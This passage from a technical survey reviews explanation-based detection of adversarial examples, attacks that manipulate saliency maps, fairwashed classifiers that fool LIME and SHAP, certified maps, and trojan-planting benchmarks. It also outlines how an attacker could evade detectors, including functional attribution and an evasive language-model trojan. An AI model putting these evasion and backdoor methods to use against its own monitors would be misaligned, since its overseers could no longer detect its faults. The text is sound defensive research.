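Evenly spread attributions are associated with robustness here because the attacker changes few features. Each added feature lowers a linear score by at most the largest absolute weight. If no weight exceeds 0.25 in magnitude, an attacker must add at least 20 features to bring a score of 5 to zero. If the detector gives a weight of −5 to a feature that the app lacks, adding that feature alone could bring the score to zero.

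An ℓ∞ attack on an image changes every pixel, so by the dual-norm argument, robustness to it is associated with sparse gradients rather than even ones. The earlier weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have E₁ scores of 0 and 1, but the sparse model withstands an ℓ∞ attack twice as large. Ranking image classifiers by evenness could therefore get their order of robustness backwards. Melis and colleagues limit their measures to sparse attacks on binary features.

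This account is incomplete because the attacker adds features that the app lacks, and both gradient × input and integrated gradients with an empty baseline give those features an attribution of zero. Evenness over the features already present measures the weights of the added features only indirectly, for example when training has limited all the weights. It measures them directly once the attacker has added the features, and Melis and colleagues outline a procedure that computes evenness on the attacked apps. Elsewhere, however, they describe computing attributions on malware from the test set, and they recommend evenness because it needs no simulated attacks. If the correlations depend on having the attacked apps, using evenness would still require simulating attacks.

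### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector of adversarial examples gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean inputs flagged.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. With clean scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and attacked scores of 0.3 and 0.5, the attacked input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

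A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds that people would use. In one test on CIFAR-100, the ML-LOO detector (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had an AUROC of 0.958. It caught 88% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 7% at a rate of 1%.

Suppose a service receives a million images, 100 of them adversarial. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector would catch 88 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. At 1%, it would catch 7 and raise about 10,000. In either case, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. Researchers usually test with similar numbers of clean and attacked images, so a much larger share of alarms are real in their tests than would be in such a service.

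### The spread of attribution scores

Yang and colleagues observed that an attack that barely changes an image can change its attributions a lot and, in particular, spread the scores over a wider range. The detector ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out) relies on this observation.

1. Find the class that the network predicts for the image.
2. Set one input feature to zero and record how far the probability of that class falls. This is the feature's attribution.
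3. Repeat for every feature.
4. Compute the interquartile range of the attributions, which is the width of the middle half of the scores.
5. Do the same for neurons in earlier layers, recording the change in each neuron's activation instead of the change in probability.
6. Combine the ranges with a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images.

If the middle half of the scores runs from −0.01 to 0.02 on a clean image and from −0.10 to 0.15 on its attacked version, the interquartile range rises from 0.03 to 0.25. Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks push images into regions where the network's output is unstable, so that hiding a single pixel can noticeably raise or lower the probability.

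An attacker can avoid such a region by pushing the image further past the decision boundary, until the network is confident in the wrong answer. A detector that used only the final probabilities would then miss the attack. Yang and colleagues included earlier layers because the activations there still showed signs of uncertainty.

The detector's training set contained 1,000 attacked images and the matching clean ones. Many of the tests used the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimiser that searches for a small ℓ2 change and has a setting for how confident the wrong answer should be. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, for the detector trained on this attack and tested on others.

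| Attack in the test | Trained on the same attack: AUROC | Trained on the same attack: detected | Trained on Carlini–Wagner: AUROC | Trained on Carlini–Wagner: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.999 | 96% | 0.879 | 21% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.997 | 82% | 0.796 | 4% |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% | 0.992 | 72% |
| Boundary | 0.997 | 92% | 0.994 | 82% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 0.984 | 45% |

DeepFool, the Boundary attack and JSMA tend to stop soon after crossing the decision boundary. The first two search for a small ℓ2 change, as Carlini–Wagner does, and JSMA is designed to change few pixels. PGD and the fast gradient sign method instead use a fixed perturbation budget to increase the loss. The detector seems to have learned to recognize images near the boundary rather than attacks in general.

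Varying the attack's confidence setting, which requires no knowledge of the detector, also made attacks harder to detect. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested detectors on Carlini–Wagner images with mixed confidence, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.840 and caught 25% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Three competing detectors did worse, with AUROCs of 0.649 or less.

### Signatures from a late layer

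Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, compute SHAP values for neurons in the penultimate layer instead of for pixels. They chose this layer because its neurons represent high-level features. They also expected adversarial examples to rely more on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

Their procedure starts with a large collection of clean images and images altered by many attacks. For each image, SHAP gives every neuron in the layer one value per class. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 such neurons and ten classes, so an image's signature is a list of 640 numbers. A small neural network then learns to distinguish the signatures of clean images from those of attacked ones.

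The detector had an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. To test it on unfamiliar attacks, Fidel and colleagues repeatedly left one combination of attack and norm out of the training data and tested on that combination. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.965 and 0.973. This is better than ML-LOO's transfer from a single attack, but the detector had the advantage of training on many kinds of attack, including close relatives of the one left out.

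It isn't clear how much the explanation contributes to detection. If a class score is a weighted sum of the penultimate neurons, the SHAP value of a neuron is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. The signature is then a shifted and rescaled copy of the activations, and a detector trained on the activations might do as well. Fidel and colleagues list earlier detectors that use activations, but don't train their own on activations for comparison.

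### Disagreement about the signal

Two studies found different effects of attacks on explanations, which is evidence against a single characteristic mark. In *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Saito and Wang (2019) used a SHAP form of integrated gradients and found that clean ImageNet photographs had larger attributions than their attacked versions. Yang and colleagues found a wider spread on attacked images. The attacks may explain the difference, because Saito and Wang used an iterative attack that can produce very confident mistakes (in their example, 99% confidence that an elephant was a ping-pong ball), and a network's probabilities change little where it is already confident. Their random forest separated clean from attacked photographs with over 99.8% accuracy, but they trained and tested it on only this family of attacks.

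In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) tried to detect PGD images by the spread of the plain gradient, measured with the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a score from the median). On CIFAR-10, they caught 93.5% of the attacks, and 99.6% of the images they flagged were adversarial. If half the test images were clean, the false-alarm rate was about 0.35%. Even this low rate would produce about 3,500 false alarms in the stream of a million images.

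The rule also changed direction between datasets. An image counted as adversarial on MNIST if its deviation was above 0.011, but on CIFAR-10 if it was below 0.75. The explanation method mattered too, since integrated gradients showed no significant difference between clean and attacked images. Melis and colleagues had found the reverse for malware, where integrated gradients was informative and the plain gradient was not. These results suggest that a developer has to use known attacks to choose the method, statistic and threshold for each dataset.

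### Attribution to trusted inputs

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a detector that attributes a network's behaviour on a new input to its behaviour on other inputs, rather than to pixels or neurons. The detector starts with a small set of trusted inputs, on which the network is known to work normally, and tests whether these can account for its behaviour on the new one.

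1. Record the network's answer on the new input and treat it as the label.
2. Make many slightly different copies of the network by taking noisy gradient steps that stay close to the trained weights.
3. Record the loss of each copy on the new input and on every trusted input.
4. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.
5. Average the correlations. A low average is suspicious.

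The idea is that if two inputs depend on the same parts of a network, their losses should change in similar ways when the weights change. Suppose a trusted photograph of an aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on four copies of the network with different weights. Another ordinary photograph of an aeroplane might have losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which have a correlation of 1 with the trusted photograph's losses. An altered photograph of a cat that the network classifies as an aeroplane might have losses of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, which have a correlation of 0 with the trusted photograph's losses.

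For small changes to the weights, the covariance of the losses on inputs z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves in each direction of weight space, while β and γ control how far the copies move. The detector therefore compares gradients, as many attribution methods do, but takes them with respect to the weights and not the input.

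Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on trojans and call their evidence on adversarial examples preliminary. In one experiment, they gave a CIFAR-10 network clean images, images with a trojan trigger, PGD images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and photographs of house numbers. When they plotted the images by the correlations between their losses, the clean and PGD images formed separate groups within each class. The separation is encouraging, but the plot does not show how many attacks the method would catch at a given false-alarm rate.

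The detector takes little time on small image networks but much more on language models. An 18-layer ResNet took 0.12 seconds per image on one H100 processor with 2,000 copies, and about 0.015 seconds with 250. A language model with 8 billion parameters took 26 seconds per input with 1,000 copies. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector on every input and using theirs to check the flagged ones.

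The trusted set must also be reliable. In a test with trojans, one version of the score averaged within each class and kept the highest result. Its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted set was replaced with images containing the trigger. Clean images are easier to obtain when detecting adversarial examples, because the developer can use held-out test data.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

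The main objection to all these results is that a real attacker may know about the detector. An adaptive attack looks for a change δ within the budget that fools the network without raising an alarm. One way is to maximise

L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ·D(x + δ),

where D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding it. A fair test counts the attack as successful only if the network answers wrongly and D stays below the threshold. High detection rates on PGD images say little about this, since plain PGD has no reason to keep D low.

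The failures of earlier detectors give good reason for the objection. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. The closest precedent for explanation-based detection is AmI ("attacks meet interpretability"), a detector for face recognition that identifies the neurons critical for individual facial attributes. Carlini re-tested it in 2019 and found that it was not robust to adversarial examples.

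| Detector | What it examines | Attacks aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| AmI | Neurons linked to facial attributes | Tried by Carlini in 2019; the detector was not robust |
| ML-LOO | Spread of attributions in several layers | None among the six attacks in the main experiments |
| SHAP signatures | Attributions of penultimate neurons | None; left to future work |
| Detector of Saito and Wang | Attributions of pixels | None |
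| Gradient spread, as tested by Bhusal and colleagues | Spread of the plain gradient | None; an expert they interviewed warned of such attacks |
| Functional attribution | Correlated losses under weight changes | A trojan trained to evade a different detector |

Yang and colleagues criticise an earlier method that trains a second network on saliency maps, because an attacker could fool both networks at once. The same criticism applies to ML-LOO's logistic regression. Its inputs come from ordinary passes through the network, so an attacker can differentiate through them. Masking every pixel at each step of the attack would take a lot of computation, but the attacker could mask a random sample of pixels instead.

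Fidel and colleagues consider an adaptive attack on SHAP signatures difficult because the computation of SHAP values isn't differentiable. This is weak protection, because SHAP values have a simple, differentiable formula when the class score is a weighted sum of the neurons in the penultimate layer. An attacker could also use a method that needs no gradients, such as the Boundary attack.

Functional attribution has passed a harder test than the others, but the test was not designed to defeat it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with a trojan whose internal activations a standard activation-based detector did not flag. Four detectors that read activations had AUROCs between 0.365 and 0.910 on this model, while functional attribution separated the inputs perfectly. The training penalised unusual activations but not unusual responses to weight changes. An attacker could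 target functional attribution by making similar copies of the network and searching for a perturbation whose losses across the copies rise and fall with those of genuine images from the target class. This attack would be slow because each step would need many copies, but it could still succeed.

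## Experiments that manipulate explanations

Detectors based on explanations work only if an attack on a network's answer also changes the attributions detectably. An attacker can also change the attributions while leaving the answer the same. Someone who checks only the label would not notice this attack, and the saliency map would mislead anyone who used it to understand the decision.

The robustness of an explanation is therefore separate from that of the decision. For example, the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked makes fragile decisions, but its saliency map is the same for every image, so no attack can change the map.

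### A robust decision with a fragile map

The reverse case needs only two features. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the larger of the two exceeds 0.5, so its score is

f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) − 0.5 = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5.

The graph of f consists of two flat pieces that meet in a fold along the line x₁ = x₂. The score is 0.51 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. The saliency map therefore attributes the score entirely to the first feature at the first point and entirely to the second feature at the second. An ℓ∞ change of 0.01 is enough to reverse the explanation, while changing the answer would take an ℓ∞ change of 0.51.

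The score is continuous at the fold, but its gradient can jump there because each flat piece has its own constant gradient. Sarpong and Commey give this as the geometric reason why the explanation maps of ReLU networks can be manipulated. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) also reverses, because the straight line from the baseline to the input stays on one side of the fold.

### Moving the map on photographs

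In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for changes to photographs that would alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They tested these attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using three kinds of explanation map: the gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. None of the attacks changed a label, and the network's confidence barely changed.

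The maps were compared by rank correlation and by how many of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels they shared. After random changes of 8 brightness levels (out of 255), less than 30% of those pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average, though the overall shape of the maps was largely intact. The overlap measure is strict because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image. The attacks changed the maps far more than the random changes did on both measures. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to manipulate.

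Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a decision by identifying the training images that affected it most. For a classifier of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five after the attack.

Their explanation starts from the approximation

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ,

where S is the score and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. For a single unit S = g(w·x), every derivative changes by the same proportion, (w·δ)·g″/g′, which an ℓ∞ attacker can make larger when there are more pixels. This accounts for a change in the size of the map but not in its pattern. If all the derivatives grow or shrink together, the normalised maps that Ghorbani and colleagues compare stay the same. Reordering the pixels requires a network that combines parts with different weights, as the two-feature model does.

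### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their explanation maps matched a chosen target. In one example, a picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. They attacked 100 ImageNet images for each of six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules. Every image kept its label, and the list of class probabilities typically changed by about 0.001. As measured by structural similarity, correlation and squared error, the new maps closely resembled their targets and the altered images closely resembled the originals.

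Inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Curvature measures how fast the perpendicular turns as a point moves along the surface. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so if the radius is 0.01, moving 0.01 along the circle turns the perpendicular by about 57 degrees. The curvature is infinite where the surface of a ReLU network folds.

Dombrowski and colleagues round off the folds by replacing ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βt)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. For such a network they prove that the direction n of the gradient satisfies

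‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ|·d(p, q) ≤ βC·d(p, q),

where p and q are nearby points with the same score, d is the distance between them along the surface, λ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C depends on the weights. A smaller β therefore lowers the limit on how far an attacker can turn the map. In the two-feature model with β = 100, the attack moves the gradient from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73). With β = 1 it only moves from (0.502, 0.498) to (0.498, 0.502).

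Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy, β-smoothing, uses softplus only to compute the explanation, so the network's decisions stay the same. It takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. When they attacked the smoothed maps directly, the maps from both β-smoothing and SmoothGrad were substantially more robust than the plain maps, though not immune.

However, the map now describes a slightly different network from the one that makes the predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues also observe that at small β, gradient maps grow more similar to those of guided backpropagation, which barely change when the network's weights are randomised. A map can thus become less informative as it becomes harder to manipulate.

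Other remedies change how the network is trained. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reduces curvature with weight decay, softplus units and a penalty on second derivatives. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) instead widens the gaps between feature scores, so that an attacker must change them more to reorder the features. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) report in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce robust attributions by itself, with almost no extra computation. They prove that the benefit often does not carry over to explanations based on transformers' attention weights, because softmax normalisation constrains those weights.

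### Models built to look harmless

The attacker may also be the model's supplier. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that someone can build a classifier that decides real cases purely by race or gender, yet for which both methods produce harmless-looking explanations. They demonstrated this on data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real cases, so a model can discriminate on real cases but not on those inputs.

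Gradients have a similar weakness. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) relies on a theorem that a function's values on the surface where the data lie don't determine its slopes in directions that leave the surface. For example, if every real input has x₂ = 0, no test on real inputs can distinguish a model with score x₁ from one with score x₁ + 100x₂. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100), so gradient saliency maps rank x₁ highest for the first model and x₂ highest for the second.

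### One-step attacks without access to the network

The image attacks above take many steps and need the network's gradients. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that takes a single step and needs only the predictions and explanations that the network returns. The attack faintly blends parts of a photograph from the network's second-ranked class into the original image. The paper measures the change in a map as the sum of absolute differences divided by the total magnitude of the original map, so the reversal in the two-feature model would count as 200%. The table gives results on ImageNet at one of the milder settings, with random noise for comparison.

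| Network and explanation | Change in map, attack | Change in map, noise | Change in confidence, attack | Change in confidence, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Vision transformer, gradient | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Vision transformer, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

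On the ResNet, noise changed the explanations nearly as much as the attack did, and at the weakest settings it changed DeepLIFT SHAP's maps more, so the ResNet result is mostly evidence that the maps are unstable. The attack made a clear difference on the transformer, whose explanations changed more than the ResNet's even though its predictions were at least as steady at most settings. The measure counts a map that merely doubles in magnitude as a 100% change, so it overstates how much a reader would notice.

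### Attacks on concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses its explanation to make its decision. Its first stage turns an image into scores between 0 and 1 for named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing", and its second stage computes the label from those scores alone. An attacker who changes the scores can change the label, and the false scores then make the wrong label look justified.

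In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) studied a model that scores 312 concepts, then uses those scores to classify birds into 15 species. When the second stage is linear, as in any linear classifier, the smallest ℓ2 change in the concept scores that lets species t overtake species y is the gap between the two species' scores divided by ‖w_t − w_y‖, where w_t and w_y are their weight vectors. Sridhar's defence adds a training term that rewards a larger minimum change.

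| Weight of the defence | Accuracy | Reported change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36.8 million |

The increase to over 4,200 and the accuracy loss of about two points, which appear together in the abstract, come from different settings. At 4,250, the model had lost more than ten points of accuracy.

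The largest figures can't be real distances between concept scores, because two lists of 312 numbers between 0 and 1 are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If altering one answer took a change of 4,250, the classifier would give every bird the same label and could hardly be right 61.6% of the time. The figures may be this large because Sridhar's fuller attack formula requires the target species to outscore every other species by exactly the same margin. This is more than an attacker needs and can take a much larger change.

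The link between concept changes and pixel changes is also weak. If the first stage changes its output by at most L per unit of input change, a concept change of size s requires a pixel change of at least s/L, but the defence does not limit L. The pixel attacks given as illustration use two photographs of albatrosses.

Even here, a robust decision doesn't guarantee a robust explanation. Fifteen species give 14 independent score gaps, so at least 298 of the 312 directions in concept space leave every gap unchanged. Changes in those directions would alter the explanation but not the label. The experiments don't show whether an attacker can produce such changes by altering pixels.

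### Certified maps

Surviving known attacks does not prove that a map is stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee for individual pixels that works with any attribution method:

1. Compute the map and mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
2. Do this for 100 copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15.
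3. Count how often each pixel receives each mark.
4. Test whether the more common mark would appear in more than a share τ = 0.75 of all possible noisy copies.
5. Certify the pixel with that mark if the test succeeds, and abstain otherwise.

A pixel with the mark "important" in 99 of the 100 copies passes. One with 60 does not.

The guarantee holds for every change to the image with an ℓ2 length below

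R = σ·Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Here Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, so R is about 0.10. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily. A mark that appears in more than 75% of the first cloud must still appear in more than half of the second if the shift is below R. The vote therefore keeps the same winner, although a fresh run on the changed image might abstain. Because the procedure estimates the shares from 100 samples, the guarantee has a confidence of 99.9% rather than certainty.

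This radius is small. Each ImageNet image used has 150,528 values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly across the image alters each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level. The budget of 8 levels in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues allows a length of about 12, more than a hundred times as much. Raising τ increases the radius but requires more samples. At τ = 0.95, no method certified any pixels. This is unavoidable with 100 samples, because a mark with a true share of 95% would win all 100 votes about 0.6% of the time, which is too often for 99.9% confidence.

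Each image requires 100 explanations. RISE produces an explanation by averaging the network's responses to 6,000 random masks, so it needs 600,000 runs of the network per image. The amount of computation limited Anani and colleagues to 100 images for each test.

Anani and colleagues certified 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks (two of the methods don't extend easily to the transformer). For maps computed at the input, RISE and LRP had the most certified pixels, while the gradient-based methods had almost none. RISE and LRP also did best in a test that deleted the certified pixels and measured the drop in confidence. For maps computed at the final layer, the gradient and guided backpropagation had very high certification rates on the convolutional networks, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern whatever the input. When four photographs were arranged in a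 grid, these two methods located the right one no better than chance. A certificate guarantees only that a pixel's mark is stable, so an uninformative map can still be certified. The certificate applies to the smoothed map of important pixels, not to the original attributions or the network's answer.

### Whether robust decisions bring robust explanations

The two-feature model shows that classification robustness and explanation robustness do not have to rise together, although several studies concluded that they do. Adversarial training may not ensure that they rise together either, because it does not directly limit curvature, as Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi pointed out.

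Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tried to change one kind of robustness without the other. They measured explanation robustness as the distance between the explanation map of an attacked image and the map the attacker wants, so a larger distance after the attack counts as more robust. They added a term to adversarial training that either penalises or rewards changes in the map under random noise. The results below are for CIFAR-10 and gradient × input, and the last column gives the distance after the attack divided by the distance before it.

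| Network and training | Accuracy under attack | Distance before | Distance after | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, adversarial | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 41% |
| Small network, with penalty | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Small network, with reward | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 40% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 68% |
| ResNet-18, with penalty | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 67% |
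| ResNet-18, with reward | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 52% |

By the study's measure, explanation robustness changed about fivefold while accuracy under attack stayed almost the same. But most of the difference in explanation robustness existed before the attack. In the small network, the attacker closed about 60% of the distance in every case. In the ResNet, the attacker closed the largest share of the distance on the version rated most robust, and that version's clean accuracy fell from 67% to 39%.

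The starting distances probably reflect how concentrated the maps are. The penalty produced maps spread over more pixels, and spread-out maps resemble one another. For example, (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) are 0.2 apart, while (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) are 1.4 apart. The evidence for the common assumption has the same problem. When Chen and colleagues strengthened adversarial training, the distance after an attack rose from 6.2 to 11.6, but the share left rose only from 60% to 62%. Their experiment is good evidence that training can change the maps a lot without changing robust accuracy, but both it and the results it disputes are weak evidence about how well those maps resist manipulation.

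### Unstable maps of unstable functions

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the saliency maps from before and after an attack may both be correct, even if they differ sharply, because the gradient measures sensitivity at one input and the attack changes the input. On this view, the network is fragile and the saliency method measures that fragility accurately. In the two-feature model, for example, raising x₁ slightly increases the score at (1.01, 1) but has no effect at (1, 1.01).

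*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) tries to separate the two sources of instability by comparing attributions only between inputs that get the same label from the network with nearly the same score. This removes cases where the map changed because the network's output was changing. It doesn't remove folds, since (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) have exactly the same score and opposite gradients.

Both maps correctly show local sensitivity, so the method is at fault only if the reader wants to know why the model answered "yes". For that purpose both maps are misleading, because either feature alone is enough for that answer. The abductive explanations over all possible inputs are {1} and {2} at both points, so the attacker doesn't change them by crossing the fold. The smoothed gradient, which gives each feature about half the credit, is also closer to these explanations than either plain gradient is.

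### Diagnosis with an attacker present

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) shows that an attacker can change a classifier's prediction while keeping the explanation close to the original. On heart recordings, with one of the three explanation methods tested, the attack produced the wrong prediction the attacker had chosen about 95% of the time. Defenders therefore can't rely on a normal-looking explanation to rule out an attack, and an unchanged prediction doesn't show that the explanation is sound either.

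When an attacker controls only some inputs, a developer should diagnose the network's general weaknesses on images the attacker could not have altered. Explanation maps of suspect images can still suggest where to look, but the developer has to check them by changing the image. For example, if the map for a picture of a truck highlights a cloud, the developer can cover the cloud and then the truck to see which one the label depends on. Smoothed maps are harder to manipulate, and certified maps rule out manipulation by perturbations smaller than a certified radius, but that radius is far smaller than the usual perturbation budgets.

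An explanation cannot show that a model is trustworthy if an attacker supplied the model, because the attacker may have shaped its behaviour on exactly the inputs that the explanation method uses. The defender has to test the model's decisions directly on realistic cases. A classifier like the one Slack and colleagues built must still discriminate against real applicants to serve its purpose, so comparing outcomes between groups would reveal the bias that LIME and SHAP missed.

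## Tests with deliberately planted faults

Because Slack and colleagues had built bias into a classifier themselves, they could show that LIME and SHAP missed it. Most researchers who test explanations have no known fault to check against and can only judge faithfulness indirectly. Researchers who plant a trojan know which trigger causes which wrong answer, so they can check whether an explanation method leads people to the trigger.

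Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and used them to test 25 explanation methods. Searching for a trojan resembles searching for an unknown bug, because an ordinary test set contains few or no examples of the trigger.

### Twelve trojans in one network

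Casper and colleagues fine-tuned the network for two passes over a training set in which they had altered a small share of the images. For each patch trojan, they pasted a 64 × 64 picture at a random position in one of every 3,000 images and gave the image the target label. They blurred the edges of the patch to keep the network from relying on sharp edges. For each style trojan, they redrew one in 3,000 images in the texture of another picture. For the natural-feature trojans, they left the pixels unchanged. They used a detector to find photographs that already contained a fork, for example, and relabelled about one in 1,500 training images.

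| Type | Trigger and wrong answer | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Jaguar → vizsla (a dog); elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → cellphone; donut → spoonbill | 31% to 43% |

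Four of the trojans each work on only one class of image. To plant these, the researchers also added the trigger to images of other classes and left their labels unchanged, so the network had to learn the combination of trigger and class. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

### Attribution maps against an edge detector

In the first test, Casper and colleagues evaluated 16 attribution methods on 100 images that already contained a patch trigger. This gave the methods a large advantage, since an engineer looking for an unknown bug would not have such images. They computed the correlation between each attribution map and a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they also scored the output of an edge detector.

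Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time, consistently beat the edge detector on both the ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG-19. The plain gradient, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two other methods that alter the input did slightly better than the edge detector on average, but the other ten, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did not.

The measure penalises maps that mark only part of the trigger. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes and mouth, a faithful map leaves most of the mask blank and gets a low score. Occlusion may benefit from its block-shaped maps. The result is good evidence that most of these maps would not draw an engineer's attention to the trigger, but weaker evidence that they are unfaithful.

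### Robust feature-level adversaries

The other nine methods need no images of the trigger. They synthesise or search for an input that pushes the network towards the target class, in the hope that it will resemble the trigger. The most successful are attacks, and the attack also serves as the explanation. If a patch that looks like a fork makes the network classify an image as a cicada, a person can identify the fault by looking at the patch.

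Ordinary adversarial perturbations look like noise, so nobody can name what they show. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, therefore let the attacker adjust the internal activations of an image generator, BigGAN, instead of the pixels. The generator turns the adjusted activations into a patch, which they paste into photographs. They look for the adjustment δ that minimises

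average over x, t and l of [ L(θ, A(x, δ, t, l), k) + R ],

where x is a photograph, t a random transformation, l a random position, A the resulting image and k the wrong label. Because of the averaging, the patch has to work on many photographs and in many positions, so it can't exploit the details of one image. The second term keeps the patch describable:

R = λ₁·V + λ₂·D + λ₃·H − λ₄·L′.

- V measures differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it suppresses noise.
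- D is large when a second network, trained to tell generated images from real ones, judges the patch to be fake.
- H is the entropy of a classifier's answer for the patch alone. It is small when the patch looks like one definite thing.
- L′ is that classifier's loss for the label k. It is large when the patch does not look like the target class.

The last three terms are optional and disguise the attack. Without them, an attack meant to make the network mistake a bee for a fly could just be a picture of a fly, which would reveal little about the network's mistakes.

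A patch might still work through some hidden pattern rather than the feature that people see in it. To check, the researchers paste a photograph of the feature they think they see into a new image. Their patches for making the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, so they pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee. Before the change, the network was 55% confident that the picture showed a bee. Afterwards, it was 97% confident that it showed a fly. For each such attack, the researchers show only the six images out of 50 on which it worked best, so the examples show that the feature can fool the network, but not how often it does.

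The patches also work when printed. The researchers printed the best ten of 100 and photographed each beside nine household objects. The network's average confidence in the wrong label was 31%, although it varied widely. By comparison, pasting in an ordinary picture of the target class gave an average confidence of 0.24% in digital tests.

### Searching for natural adversarial features

It took a person to get from coloured circles to a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with a search for natural adversarial features using embeddings (SNAFUE):

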